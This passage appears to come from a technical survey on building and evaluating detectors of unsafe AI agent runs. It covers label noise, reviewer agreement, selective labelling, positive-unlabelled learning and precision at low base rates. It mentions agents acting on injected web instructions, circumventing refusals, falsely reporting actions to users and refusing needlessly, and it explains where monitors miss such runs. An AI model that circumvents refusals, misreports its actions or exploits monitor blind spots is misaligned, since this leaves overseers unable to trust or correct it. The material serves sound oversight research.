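| The agent's final reply | 71% | 22% | 18% |
| Language model judge only | 86% | 11% | 9% |
| Programmatic checks only | 89% | 7% | 14% |
| Checks and judge | 96% | 3% | 4% |

The final reply is poor evidence of what an agent did, because the agent can claim to have shared a file when the call failed, or reply cautiously after sharing it. Programmatic checks can confirm that a forbidden change took place, so they missed fewer unsafe runs than the judge did. The judge was better at recognising needless refusals, which requires assessing whether the agent had a good reason to refuse.

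These figures measure agreement with the final labels, not accuracy. The same checks and judges helped produce those labels, so any mistake they passed on to a final label counts as agreement. This inflates the 96% in particular.

### When definitions disagree

Even careful annotators will label the same run differently if their datasets define the classes differently. When an agent reads a malicious instruction on a web page and ignores it, AgentDrift puts the run in a separate class for failed attacks, which makes up 12% of the dataset. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, AgentDoG counts such runs as safe.

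A detector's score can change considerably depending on whether the labels count every attempted attack or only the successful ones. DriftNet flagged 763 of the 775 successful attacks in its test set and none of the 218 that the agent resisted. Its recall is therefore 98.5% for an operator who wants to know when an agent has acted on an attack, but 76.8% for one who wants to know about every attempted attack.

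Datasets also differ in how they label failed attempts. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, has a separate label for incomplete, malformed or misdirected actions, so that an incompetent agent is not counted as a safe one. In HINTBench, trying to edit a document with read-only access is a violation if the consequences could be serious. By that standard, the refused requests at steps 3 and 6 of the portal log might already be unsafe.

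A training set that merges several benchmarks, as TACIT's did, inherits these differences. Adeniji and colleagues recommend reporting each automatic label with its evidence, whether the question applied to that run, whether the run was cut short, and any human corrections. With that information, a developer could at least convert some labels from one scheme to another.

### Why small error rates matter when unsafe runs are rare

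Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs, of which 100 are unsafe. The labelling process labels 2% of the safe runs as unsafe and 10% of the unsafe runs as safe. The table compares the resulting labels with those for a set in which half the runs are unsafe and the error rates are the same.

| | 1% unsafe | 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct "unsafe" labels | 90 | 4,500 |
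| Safe runs labelled "unsafe" | 198 | 100 |
| All "unsafe" labels | 288 | 4,600 |
| Share of "unsafe" labels that are wrong | 69% | 2% |

In the first set, more than two-thirds of the training examples labelled unsafe are actually safe. That share would fall below 10% only if the process mislabelled no more than about one safe run in 1,000.

Labelling errors also distort test results. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 unsafe runs, but measured against these labels it would have a precision of 90% and a recall of 31% (90 of 288). A detector that had learnt to reproduce the labelling errors would score 100% on both.

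There is little direct evidence of how label noise affects detectors of unsafe agent behaviour. *AgentAuditor* (2025) describes a judge that reasons from 24 labelled example runs. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled half of them, the judge's overall performance fell below the baseline. This is an extreme test, because with two classes, labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The errors were also random, whereas real errors tend to follow a pattern.

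A better test would imitate the mistakes annotators make. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for detectors of false statements. One version of its training data uses all the dissenting labels from a single annotator, to simulate a poorly trained annotator. Another uses dissenting labels chosen at random, to simulate poor quality control. The same approach should work for agent logs if dataset builders publish each annotator's labels.

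### Agreement corrected for chance

Two reviewers who label nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time even if they guess. Measures of agreement such as Cohen's kappa (for two reviewers) and Fleiss' kappa (for more) correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In HINTBench, the three annotators all agreed on 816 runs and split two to one on the other 331. The average agreement between pairs of annotators is therefore (816 + 331/3) / 1,147, or 81%. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.54, which implies a chance agreement of about 58%. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), raw agreement was lower, at 77%, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.74. Much of this difference may arise because AURA-Eval pools three questions with different sets of labels, and labels from different sets can't match by chance.

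Kappa also depends on the base rate. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of unsafe runs, wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, and make their errors independently.

| | 50% unsafe | 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 89% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Chance that one reviewer's flag is confirmed by the other | 88% | 30% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns, yet kappa drops sharply. *DialToM* (2026), a dialogue benchmark, avoids this "kappa paradox" by using Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. But AC1 is high in the last column mainly because the reviewers agree on so many easy safe runs. The bottom row is more useful to an operator because it shows how far to trust a single reviewer's flag.

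All of these measures assume that reviewers work independently. None can show that a label is correct, since two reviewers who share a misunderstanding can agree perfectly.

### Estimating how reliable each reviewer is

A majority vote gives every reviewer equal weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each reviewer's error rates and the true labels together, without an answer key. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends their method when several language models label the same items and each may have its own bias.

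Let π be the share of runs that are unsafe. For a given set of votes, let A be the probability of those votes if the run is unsafe, and B their probability if it is safe. Then

P(unsafe | votes) = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B).

Suppose 10% of runs are unsafe and three reviewers each catch 90% of them. Reviewer 1 wrongly flags 2% of safe runs, while reviewers 2 and 3 each wrongly flag 30%. If reviewer 1 votes "safe" and reviewers 2 and 3 vote "unsafe", the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for an unsafe run and 0.98 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.088 for a safe run. Since 10% of runs are unsafe, the probability that this run is unsafe is 9%, although the majority called it unsafe. If reviewers 1 and 2 vote "unsafe" and reviewer 3 votes "safe", the probability is 68%.

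The error rates are unknown at first, so the method starts with a guess at each run's label, such as the majority vote. It then calculates the probability for each run as above, uses those probabilities to update π and the reviewers' error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. For example, if three runs have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and a reviewer flagged only the first, that reviewer's estimated recall is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1), or 56%.

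Estimating reviewers' error rates from their votes requires at least three reviewers or some outside information. With two reviewers and two classes, there are five unknowns (two error rates per reviewer and π, the share of cases in one class), but the votes give only three independent frequencies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two reviewers, both language models, so it anchored the estimates with 400 human labels.

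The method also assumes that reviewers err independently on runs of the same class. Two related language models may well make the same mistakes, and the method would then treat their agreement as strong evidence. It also assumes that all runs of a class are equally hard to label. An extension called GLAD relaxes this assumption by estimating the difficulty of each run. Neither method appears to have been used in published work on agent safety logs.

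### Correcting the training loss

*Adjudicator* (2025) divides methods for learning from noisy labels into two broad families. One makes training tolerate the errors, and the other finds the errors and corrects or removes them. Loss correction, which Natarajan and colleagues introduced in 2013, belongs to the first family. The loss is the penalty that training minimises. If developers know how often labels flip, they can adjust this penalty so that, on average, it equals the penalty under correct labels.

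Let a be the probability that an unsafe run gets a "safe" label, and b the probability that a safe run gets an "unsafe" label. Let U be the ordinary loss if the run is unsafe and S the loss if it is safe. The corrected losses are

for a run labelled "unsafe": ((1 − b)U − aS) / (1 − a − b)

for a run labelled "safe": ((1 − a)S − bU) / (1 − a − b).

In the example of 10,000 runs, a = 0.10 and b = 0.02. Each "unsafe" label then counts as 1.114 unsafe runs and −0.114 safe ones, and each "safe" label as 1.023 safe runs and −0.023 unsafe ones. The negative weights cancel the errors in the total, so the 288 "unsafe" labels and 9,712 "safe" labels add up to exactly 100 unsafe runs.

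When unsafe runs are rare, this correction is very sensitive to b. If the developers believed b was 1%, the corrected total would be 211 unsafe runs. If they believed it was 3%, the total would be −14, which is impossible. Checking 500 random safe runs would estimate b only to within about 1.2 percentage points, which is not precise enough to rule out either mistake.

The method also assumes that the chance of a label being flipped depends only on the true class. SafetyDrift's labels probably violate this assumption, because they come from rules that ignore the contents of emails, which concentrates the errors in tasks that involve sending messages. It is unclear whether anyone has applied loss correction to agent logs.

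### Finding labels that are probably wrong

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, looks for individual errors. The developers divide the runs into parts, train a model on all but one part and use it to predict the labels in the part left out, until every run has a prediction. For each class j, the threshold is

t(j) = the average predicted probability of j among runs labelled j.

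The method flags a run as probably mislabelled if the predicted probability of the other class reaches that class's threshold.

In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, an ideal model of the noisy labels would give every unsafe run a 0.90 probability of an "unsafe" label and every safe run a 0.98 probability of a "safe" one. The thresholds would then be 0.295 for "unsafe" and 0.979 for "safe". The method would flag all ten missed unsafe runs, since 0.90 is far above 0.295. It would also flag all 198 mislabelled safe runs, but only because 0.98 is slightly above 0.979. If the model gave those 198 runs a 0.97 probability of a "safe" label, the method would flag none of them.

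Confident learning's results on other kinds of data vary widely. On several sets of labelled images, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that 92% to 97% of the flagged labels were wrong. With 20% random noise, the figure was 76%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared the method with a full review of 40,000 scanned pages, in which people found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated the error rate at 2% to 6%, depending on the model, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

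The scanned pages are probably the better guide to agent logs, because labelling errors in agent logs are likely to cluster on ambiguous cases that also confuse the model. Consistent errors are even harder to find. If a labelling rule wrongly marks every email as a leak, the model will learn to predict that mark, and no email will stand out. *Agentic generation of verifiable rules for deterministic, self-expanding reaction classification* (2026) used the method in chemistry to estimate errors in labels from a language model, but there appears to be no published use on agent safety logs.

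### A small set that experts have checked

A set of runs with expert-checked labels helps with all the other remedies. Developers can use it to estimate how often each reviewer errs, to estimate the flip rates for loss correction, and to test whether flagged labels are wrong. If they also use it to measure a detector, it has to be separate from the training data.

Experts can correct wrong "unsafe" labels much more easily than wrong "safe" ones. In the example, they could read all 288 runs labelled "unsafe" and remove the 198 mistakes, leaving 90 correctly labelled unsafe runs for training. But another ten unsafe runs are among the 9,712 labelled "safe", and a random sample of 500 of those would miss all ten about 60% of the time. If the experts found none in the sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe runs among those labelled "safe" would be about 0.6%, or 58 missed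 runs. The 90 known unsafe runs could then be anywhere from about 61% to nearly all of the true total.

Expert checking also assumes that there is a right answer. The annotators of AURA-Eval discussed their definitions before they started and had the full rubric on screen, yet eight samples had to be removed because the request was unclear or more than one label was defensible. The researchers kept every annotator's original label next to the final one, so a developer can see which cases were close. If experts keep disagreeing about the same kind of run, adding reviewers will not settle the label until the operator has written down what the agent may do.

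## Learning when only some runs have been reviewed

Most runs never get a label, because reviewers have little time and mainly read runs that raised an alarm. Suppose the earlier detector, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, scores 10,000 runs, of which 200 are concerning. Suppose also that reviewers read all the runs that raise an alarm and no others.

| | Alarm, reviewed | No alarm, not reviewed | Total |
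|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning runs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless runs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

If the operator counts unreviewed runs as safe, the detector's recall appears to be 100%, since every known concerning run raised an alarm. The 40 misses also enter the next training set as examples of safe behaviour. These misses probably have something in common. For example, if the detector is good at spotting circumvented refusals but bad at spotting false reports to the user, most of the misses will be false reports, and the next detector will learn to treat false reports as safe. A better detector that flagged them would be penalised in testing because its correct alarms would be counted as false alarms.

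Leaving out the unreviewed runs does not solve the problem, because about 25% of the remaining runs would be concerning, compared with 2% of real traffic, and all the harmless examples would be runs that had looked suspicious. The operator also couldn't measure the false positive rate, because all 650 reviewed runs had raised an alarm.

Doctors face the same problem when they establish a diagnosis only in the patients they chose to test. This is called verification bias in medicine and selective labels in machine learning. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart disease prediction, traces the idea to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Automatic blocking adds to the problem, as with the approval gates described earlier. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes the same effect with blocked payments.

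Repeated rounds of review and retraining can turn a small difference into a large one. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two districts each day. The officer picks a district at random, with probability proportional to its recorded crimes, and only crimes found on a visit are recorded. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. An operator who assigned reviewers to types of task by the number of past incidents could likewise end up reviewing only one type. Adding residents' reports to the model reduced the distortion but did not remove it. User reports of agents' misbehaviour are patchier and would probably help less.

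### Learning from confirmed cases and an unlabelled pool

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from confirmed examples of one class, called the positive class, and a mixed pool without labels. If concerning runs are the positive class, the operator needs some confirmed incidents but no confirmed safe runs. The best-known result comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. If the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, then for any run

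P(labelled) = c × P(concerning),

where c is the share of concerning runs that have a label. This holds because a run gets a label only if it is concerning and someone selects it, and the chance of selection is the same for every concerning run. A developer can therefore train an ordinary classifier to separate labelled runs from unlabelled ones, then divide its output by c. To rank runs, even the division is unnecessary, because it does not change their order.

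Suppose that 50 of the 200 concerning runs, chosen at random, have a label, so c is 25%. The agent tried again after a refusal in 400 of the 10,000 runs, and 30 of those have a label. The classifier would give such a run a 7.5% chance of having a label (30/400). Dividing by 0.25 gives a 30% chance that it is concerning. About 120 of the 400 runs are therefore concerning, including 90 of the 370 without a label. A developer who treated unlabelled runs as safe would have put the chance that such a run is concerning at 7.5%.

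In practice c is unknown. Elkan and Noto estimate it as the average score that the classifier gives to labelled positives. On simulated data they got 0.193 from 20 labelled examples, when the true value was 0.2. But this works only if positives are easy to tell from negatives. In the example, the labelled retries all score 7.5%, so this method would estimate c at 7.5% and imply that all 400 retries were concerning. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) explains that the data alone cannot determine c. Fifty labelled runs could come from 200 concerning runs with a quarter labelled, or from 100 with half labelled.

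Another approach builds the correction into the training loss. Let π be the share of the pool that is concerning. Let A be the average loss on labelled concerning runs when the target is "concerning", B the average loss on the same runs when the target is "safe", and D the average loss on the pool when the target is "safe". Concerning runs in the pool contribute about πB to D, so the corrected loss subtracts that amount:

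loss = πA + (D − πB).

The part in brackets estimates the loss on safe runs. The true loss can't be negative, but the estimate can be if a flexible model memorises the labelled runs, which makes B very large. With π = 2%, D = 0.05 and B = 4, the bracket equals −0.03, and training would keep rewarding the model for memorising. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the bracket with zero whenever it is negative.

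They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. By the end of training, the network trained with the uncorrected bracket had a higher loss on new images than a network trained on just 100 even and 50 odd digits. The non-negative version had the lowest final loss of the three. However, about half of the images were even, and the method assumes that π is known. For agent runs, π is small and uncertain. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the estimator to imbalanced classes, but it still needs an estimate of π.

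### When the detector chose what people reviewed

Both methods assume that the labelled runs are a random sample of the concerning ones. In the table of 10,000 runs, c is 80% overall, but 100% for runs that raised an alarm and zero for the rest. If the missed runs are mostly false reports, the classifier will give false reports a score near zero, and dividing that score by 0.8 leaves it near zero.

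Bekker and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the chance that a concerning run is labelled, called the propensity score e, depend on the run's features. Each labelled run then stands for 1/e concerning runs. If 10% of false reports are labelled, each labelled one counts as ten concerning runs and minus nine safe ones. As in loss correction, the negative weight cancels errors on average, here those from counting the unlabelled false reports as safe.

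If e is zero for some kind of run, there are no labelled examples of that kind to reweight, and no formula can recover them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes strict overlap, a condition that rules this case out. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even when the records contain everything relevant.

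Bekker and colleagues show that developers can estimate e from the data only if e depends on fewer features than the class does. A detector that reads the whole log breaks that condition. However, operators set the review policy, so they can record e instead of estimating it.

### Sorting false alarms from genuine ones

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, apply these ideas to the runs that raised an alarm. They treat safe runs as the positive class, with 40 safe runs that raised no alarm as the confirmed examples and the alarms as the unlabelled pool. They aim to rank the alarms so that reviewers see the likeliest false ones first. They tested this on four benchmark-detector pairs.

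| Benchmark | Detector | Alarms tested | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |

False and genuine alarms were interleaved in the detectors' own scores, so raising the threshold would not have separated them.

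This is an extreme case of selection by a detector. The detector flagged none of the 40 reference runs, so no false alarm could be among them. Any method has to assume that false alarms resemble the references in some way that the detector missed.

The first stage trains a model to score alarms. A simple classifier first learns to separate the references from the alarms, which approximates the detector's dividing line. The method then shifts each reference towards that line, to imitate a safe run that almost raised an alarm, and gives less weight to references it has to shift further. The scoring model learns to score the shifted references above the alarms, but training lowers the scores of safe-looking alarms less strongly. Models trained this way rank alarms differently depending on their random starting values, so Yan and colleagues train three and teach a "student" model to reproduce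 their median ranking.

The second stage adjusts the student's ranking without changing the student itself. It sorts runs into smaller and larger groups, and moves an alarm up if the references strongly support its group. It also compares alarms across groups, and makes larger adjustments where the three models are likely to agree. A basic model had an AUPRC of 0.584. The first stage raised this to 0.619 and the second to 0.644.

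The next table compares the full method with alternatives. PULDA is the best of the eight existing positive-unlabelled methods tested. The values in the random row follow from the shares of false alarms above.

| Ranking | AUPRC | False alarms in top 5% (27 alarms) | In top 20% (104 alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, expected | 0.491 | 12.6 | 48.9 |
| Detector's own score | 0.534 | 12.0 | 50.0 |
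| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.578 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA | 0.592 | 17.0 | 53.3 |
| Full method | 0.644 | 22.7 | 65.0 |

The full method's AUPRC of 0.6444 is 5.27 percentage points above PULDA and 16.98 above the weakest of the eight. Reviewers with time for only 5% of alarms would find 33.3% more false alarms using the full method than using PULDA, or between five and six more among 27. Ranking alarms by the detectors' own scores did about as well as random order, although another table in the paper lists most of those figures as unavailable.

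The comparison may be unfair to the older methods. Several of them need an estimate of the share of safe runs among the alarms, which is π in the formula above. The true share was 39% to 58%, but they appear to have been given a figure of 1% to 2.4%, which the new method uses for a different purpose. Multiplying this figure by up to eight did not help PULDA, but the result was still at most 19%.

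Yan and colleagues also ran a larger test with 4,054 alarms from Agent-SafetyBench, of which 638 (16%) were false. The top 5% of their ranking contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for PULDA, and their AUPRC was 4.3 points higher (95% interval 3.1 to 5.6). The 40 references came from other cases in the same benchmark, so an operator with different tasks might see a smaller gain.

The ranking is too weak to use for dismissing alarms automatically. In the four main settings, it placed a false alarm above a genuine one only 62% of the time (an AUROC of 0.617). In the larger test, more than half of the roughly 200 alarms it ranked as most likely false were genuine. The researchers keep every alarm active and intend the ranking only for human review. The method also works on batches of alarms, so it is better suited to reviewing a weekly backlog than to deciding whether to pause a running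 agent.

More fundamentally, it only reorders alarms, so the 40 missed runs in the table at the start of this section would never enter the queue. Clearing false alarms faster could give reviewers time to look for those misses, but only if someone gives them runs that raised no alarm.

### Reviewing a random sample

Operators can find misses by reviewing some of the other runs at random, with a probability that they set in advance and record. A reviewed run that had probability p of review counts as 1/p runs. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz-Thompson estimator after a 1952 paper on surveys. Ensign and colleagues use a version of it to correct their policing model, by discounting crimes found in districts that the police visit often.

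Suppose the operator reviews all 650 alarms and a random 10% of the 9,350 other runs. On average, the 935 extra reviews will find four of the 40 misses. The estimated number of concerning runs is then

160/1 + 4/0.1 = 200,

which gives the correct recall of 80%. Chance matters a lot with so few cases. Finding two misses would give a recall of 89%, and finding six would give 73%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which compares a language model judge with human review of transaction agents in production, argues that developers should use a measured miss rate to correct their reported quality figures as well as publishing it.

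The operator can review some runs with higher probability than others. Suppose 850 of the runs without an alarm scored just below the threshold and include 30 of the 40 misses. The operator could review half of those 850 runs and 5% of the other 8,500. This takes 850 reviews instead of 935, and the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 19 to 15. The drawback is that a single miss found among the 8,500 counts as 20. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) describes a method that adjusts such probabilities as labels come in, to get the most precise estimate from a fixed number of labels.

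A language model's verdicts can reduce the uncertainty further. In augmented inverse-probability weighting, the operator counts the runs that the model classifies as concerning, then uses the random sample to correct that count. Suppose the model classifies 150 of the 10,000 runs as concerning. In a random 12% of the runs, human reviewers find six more concerning runs than the model did. The corrected estimate is 150 + 6/0.12 = 200.

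*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in a simulation with 48 types of run. Correcting a judge type by type, using a separate set of 4,800 labelled runs, left an average error of 0.077. Labelling a random 12% of the runs of interest reduced it to about 0.02. The paper does not report how many runs made up that 12%, so it is unclear which approach needed fewer labels.

Random review also helps train the next detector, with the same weights applied to the training loss. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated an insurer that learns from each claim it investigates. When the insurer always chose the claim it rated most likely to be fraudulent, it picked the same kind of claim every time, and after 1,000 investigations its estimates had settled on wrong values. When it chose at random in proportion to the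 predicted probability of fraud, its estimates settled around the true values. The simulated claims had only two features, and the researchers have not proved that the result holds in general.

To use these weights, operators have to keep records of the runs that reviewers judged harmless as well as the confirmed incidents. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but record only the positive results. An operator who stores only confirmed incidents likewise can't tell runs that were judged harmless from runs that were never reviewed, and has to learn from positive and unlabelled data even though the reviews produced negative labels.

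The weights are correct only if reviewers read every run selected at random. If they skip long logs, the estimate will undercount misses in long runs. The weights also multiply reviewers' mistakes, so each harmless run wrongly flagged in the 10% sample counts as ten misses.

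## Training and testing when concerning runs are very rare

The earlier examples mostly assumed that 1% or 2% of runs were concerning, which kept the arithmetic simple. The real share could be far lower. Suppose it is one in 10,000, and an operator applies SafetyDrift's monitor to 10 million runs. In testing, Dhodapkar and Pishori measured its recall at 94.7% and its false positive rate at 11.8%.

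| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning runs | 947 | 53 | 1,000 |
| Harmless runs | 1,179,882 | 8,819,118 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 1,180,829 | 8,819,171 | 10,000,000 |

About one alarm in 1,250 is correct. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would reach a concerning run about once every 42 hours of work, and might well dismiss it after so many false alarms. Yan and colleagues cite research showing that repeated false warnings make people less willing to respond to later ones.

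For half the alarms to be correct, false alarms can't outnumber true ones. With recall r and base rate b, the false positive rate would have to be

f = rb / (1 − b) = 0.947 × 0.0001 / 0.9999 = 0.0095%,

or one false alarm in about 10,600 harmless runs. That is 1,250 times lower than the measured rate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector is this good, an operator would need about 32,000 harmless test runs without a single false alarm. SafetyDrift's test set had 34.

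### Scores from balanced benchmarks

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent logs. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal samples, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

The next table shows how much this matters. Abbasi and colleagues trained two of its detectors on the synthetic AgentDrift runs: a logistic regression on features such as tool counts, and a small network that reads the sequence of tool calls. Another detector comes from *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026), which looked for malicious content in the buttons and forms that agents generate. The precision figures are calculated from each detector's recall and false positive rate.

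| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 50% unsafe | At 2% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% | 89% | 14% | 0.08% |
| Logistic regression | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 8% | 0.04% |
| Sequence network | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 24% | 0.15% |
| AegisUI classifier | 74.0% | 0.5% | 99% | 75% | 1.5% |

Uddin and Hajira's classifier raised three false alarms in 600 harmless samples, so their claim that it almost never raises one is fair for the test. If one sample in 10,000 were malicious, about 68 of every 69 alarms would be false. Three errors are also too few to measure the false positive rate well, so the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.5%. That would put the precision between 0.5% and 7% at the same share of malicious samples.

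Some test sets contain more bad runs than good ones. The synthetic part of HINTBench, from Wang and colleagues, has 400 risky runs and 136 safe ones, so flagging every run gives a precision of 75%. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) ran a test on 660 runs, of which 596 had failed, so flagging every run would give a precision of 90%. They expect precision to be low where failures are rare and recommend using failure monitors to rank runs for review.

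Precision also depends on the kind of harmless runs being monitored. AgentDrift includes hard negatives, which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. The logistic regression flagged 39% of these, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless runs. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. An operator whose agents often meet refusals and retry legitimately should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

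### How AUROC can hide a poor detector

AUROC does not change with the base rate, so it can stay high while nearly every alarm is false. As a hypothetical example, two detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.99, are applied to the same 10 million runs.

Detector A gives all 1,000 concerning runs the same score, and 1% of harmless runs (99,990) score higher. To catch any concerning runs, an operator would have to read about 100 alarms for each one, a precision of about 1%. The AUPRC is also about 0.01. Detector B scores 980 of the concerning runs above every harmless run and scores the other 20 at random. Its AUPRC is about 0.98, and an operator could use it immediately.

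Abbasi and colleagues' detectors show a milder version of this. The logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its AUPRC was 0.232 and it raised 12 false alarms for every true one. The sequence network had an AUROC of 0.936 and an AUPRC of 0.382.

Their test set was about half attacks, so they had to adjust the AUPRC to the lower rate. One way is to discard most of the attacks until 2% are left, but that wastes scarce data. They instead kept every run and recalculated precision at each threshold:

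AUPRC at base rate b = sum over thresholds of (gain in recall × precision at b).

Discarding attacks made the confidence interval for the logistic regression about 2.5 times as wide. An operator can similarly measure recall on a few hundred known unsafe runs and the false positive rate on a large sample of ordinary traffic, then combine the two. At the assumed rate, about three in 32,000 runs of that traffic will be concerning, so someone still has to read whatever the detector flags.

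### What each training method changes

Rarity also affects training. The usual loss for a run is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If one run in 10,000 is unsafe, a model that gives every run a 0.01% chance of being unsafe has an average loss of about 0.001, even though it can't tell safe runs from unsafe ones. Learning to recognise the unsafe runs can therefore reduce the average loss by only about 0.001 at most.

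Milder imbalance can also lead a model to predict the most common label almost every time. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a controller that decides whether a reasoning model should stop, rethink or try another approach. For one model, 84% to 90% of the training labels were "stop", and ordinary training produced a controller that chose "stop" almost every time.

Take a training set of 10,000 runs, 100 of them unsafe. Class weights multiply the loss on each run by

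w = N / (K × n),

where N is the number of runs, K the number of classes and n the number of runs in that class. An unsafe run gets a weight of 50 and a safe run about 0.5, so a mistake on an unsafe run costs 99 times as much. The data stay the same. However, the weights also amplify labelling errors, and in the earlier example of noisy labels, 198 of the 288 runs labelled "unsafe" were really safe.

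Oversampling repeats the unsafe runs. Showing each one 99 times has the same effect on the average loss as the weights above, and the model can just as easily memorise the 100 particular runs. SMOTE is meant to add variety by creating new examples between an unsafe example and one of its nearest unsafe neighbours. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026) describes this for numerical telemetry from physical systems. Two agent logs have no meaningful midpoint, so a developer could use SMOTE only on numerical features of the logs, such as a model's activations.

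Undersampling discards safe runs instead. Keeping 400 of the 9,900 would make 20% of the training set unsafe and shorten training considerably, but the remaining safe runs would be less varied. A detector that may raise only one false alarm in 10,000 safe runs has to classify even very unusual ones correctly, and a small sample leaves these out.

Focal loss changes the weight of each run according to how well the model already handles it:

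focal loss = −α(1 − p)^γ log p.

Here α is an ordinary class weight, and γ controls how quickly the loss shrinks for easy runs. With γ = 2 and α = 1:

| Probability given to the correct label | Ordinary loss | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.865 |

Focal loss counts a badly misjudged run about 1,800 times as much as an easy one, compared with 22 times under the ordinary loss. This keeps thousands of easy safe runs from dominating training. But a mislabelled run also looks badly misjudged, so focal loss probably suits clean labels better than noisy ones.

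A developer can also train on harmless runs that are easily mistaken for concerning ones (hard negatives). In the portal example, these would include runs in which an agent is refused, asks for permission, receives it and tries again. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tested this kind of selection on a content filter in production. The selected set included every example that the current filter got wrong or classified with low confidence, plus a sample of the easy ones. On one new threat, training on 2,740 selected examples gave an F1 of 98.6%, compared with 97.3% for all 4,000. On another, training on 2,235 selected examples gave an F1 within 0.02 points of that from the full set.

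That study also warns against training only on hard examples. If the current filter misses most examples of a threat, nearly all the hard examples are harmful, and a new filter trained on them alone learns to flag too much. The training data must also include easy examples to restore the balance. Including hard negatives doesn't guarantee a good result either, since the logistic regression that flagged 39% of hard negatives had been trained on similar ones.

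### Better ranking or a moved threshold

All of these methods make the model's scores a poor guide to real probabilities. A model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs behaves as if half of all runs were unsafe. If π is the share of unsafe runs in training, b the share in real traffic and s the model's score, the corrected odds are

s/(1 − s) × (1 − π)/π × b/(1 − b).

The corrected odds that a run is concerning are the model's odds divided by the odds in the training data, then multiplied by the odds in deployment. For a model trained on balanced data, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one deployed run in 10,000 is concerning, the corrected odds are 99 × 1 × 1/9,999, or about 1 to 101, so the run has about a 1% chance of being concerning. For the chance to reach 50%, the score would have to be 0.9999.

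Class weights need the same correction. In the training set with 100 unsafe runs, weighting those runs 99 times as heavily as the safe ones makes the effective value of π 50%. A developer who knows how the training sample was chosen can instead use the inverse-probability weights described earlier. In one experiment in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, weights of 100 for unsafe examples and 2 for ordinary safe ones restored the original proportions.

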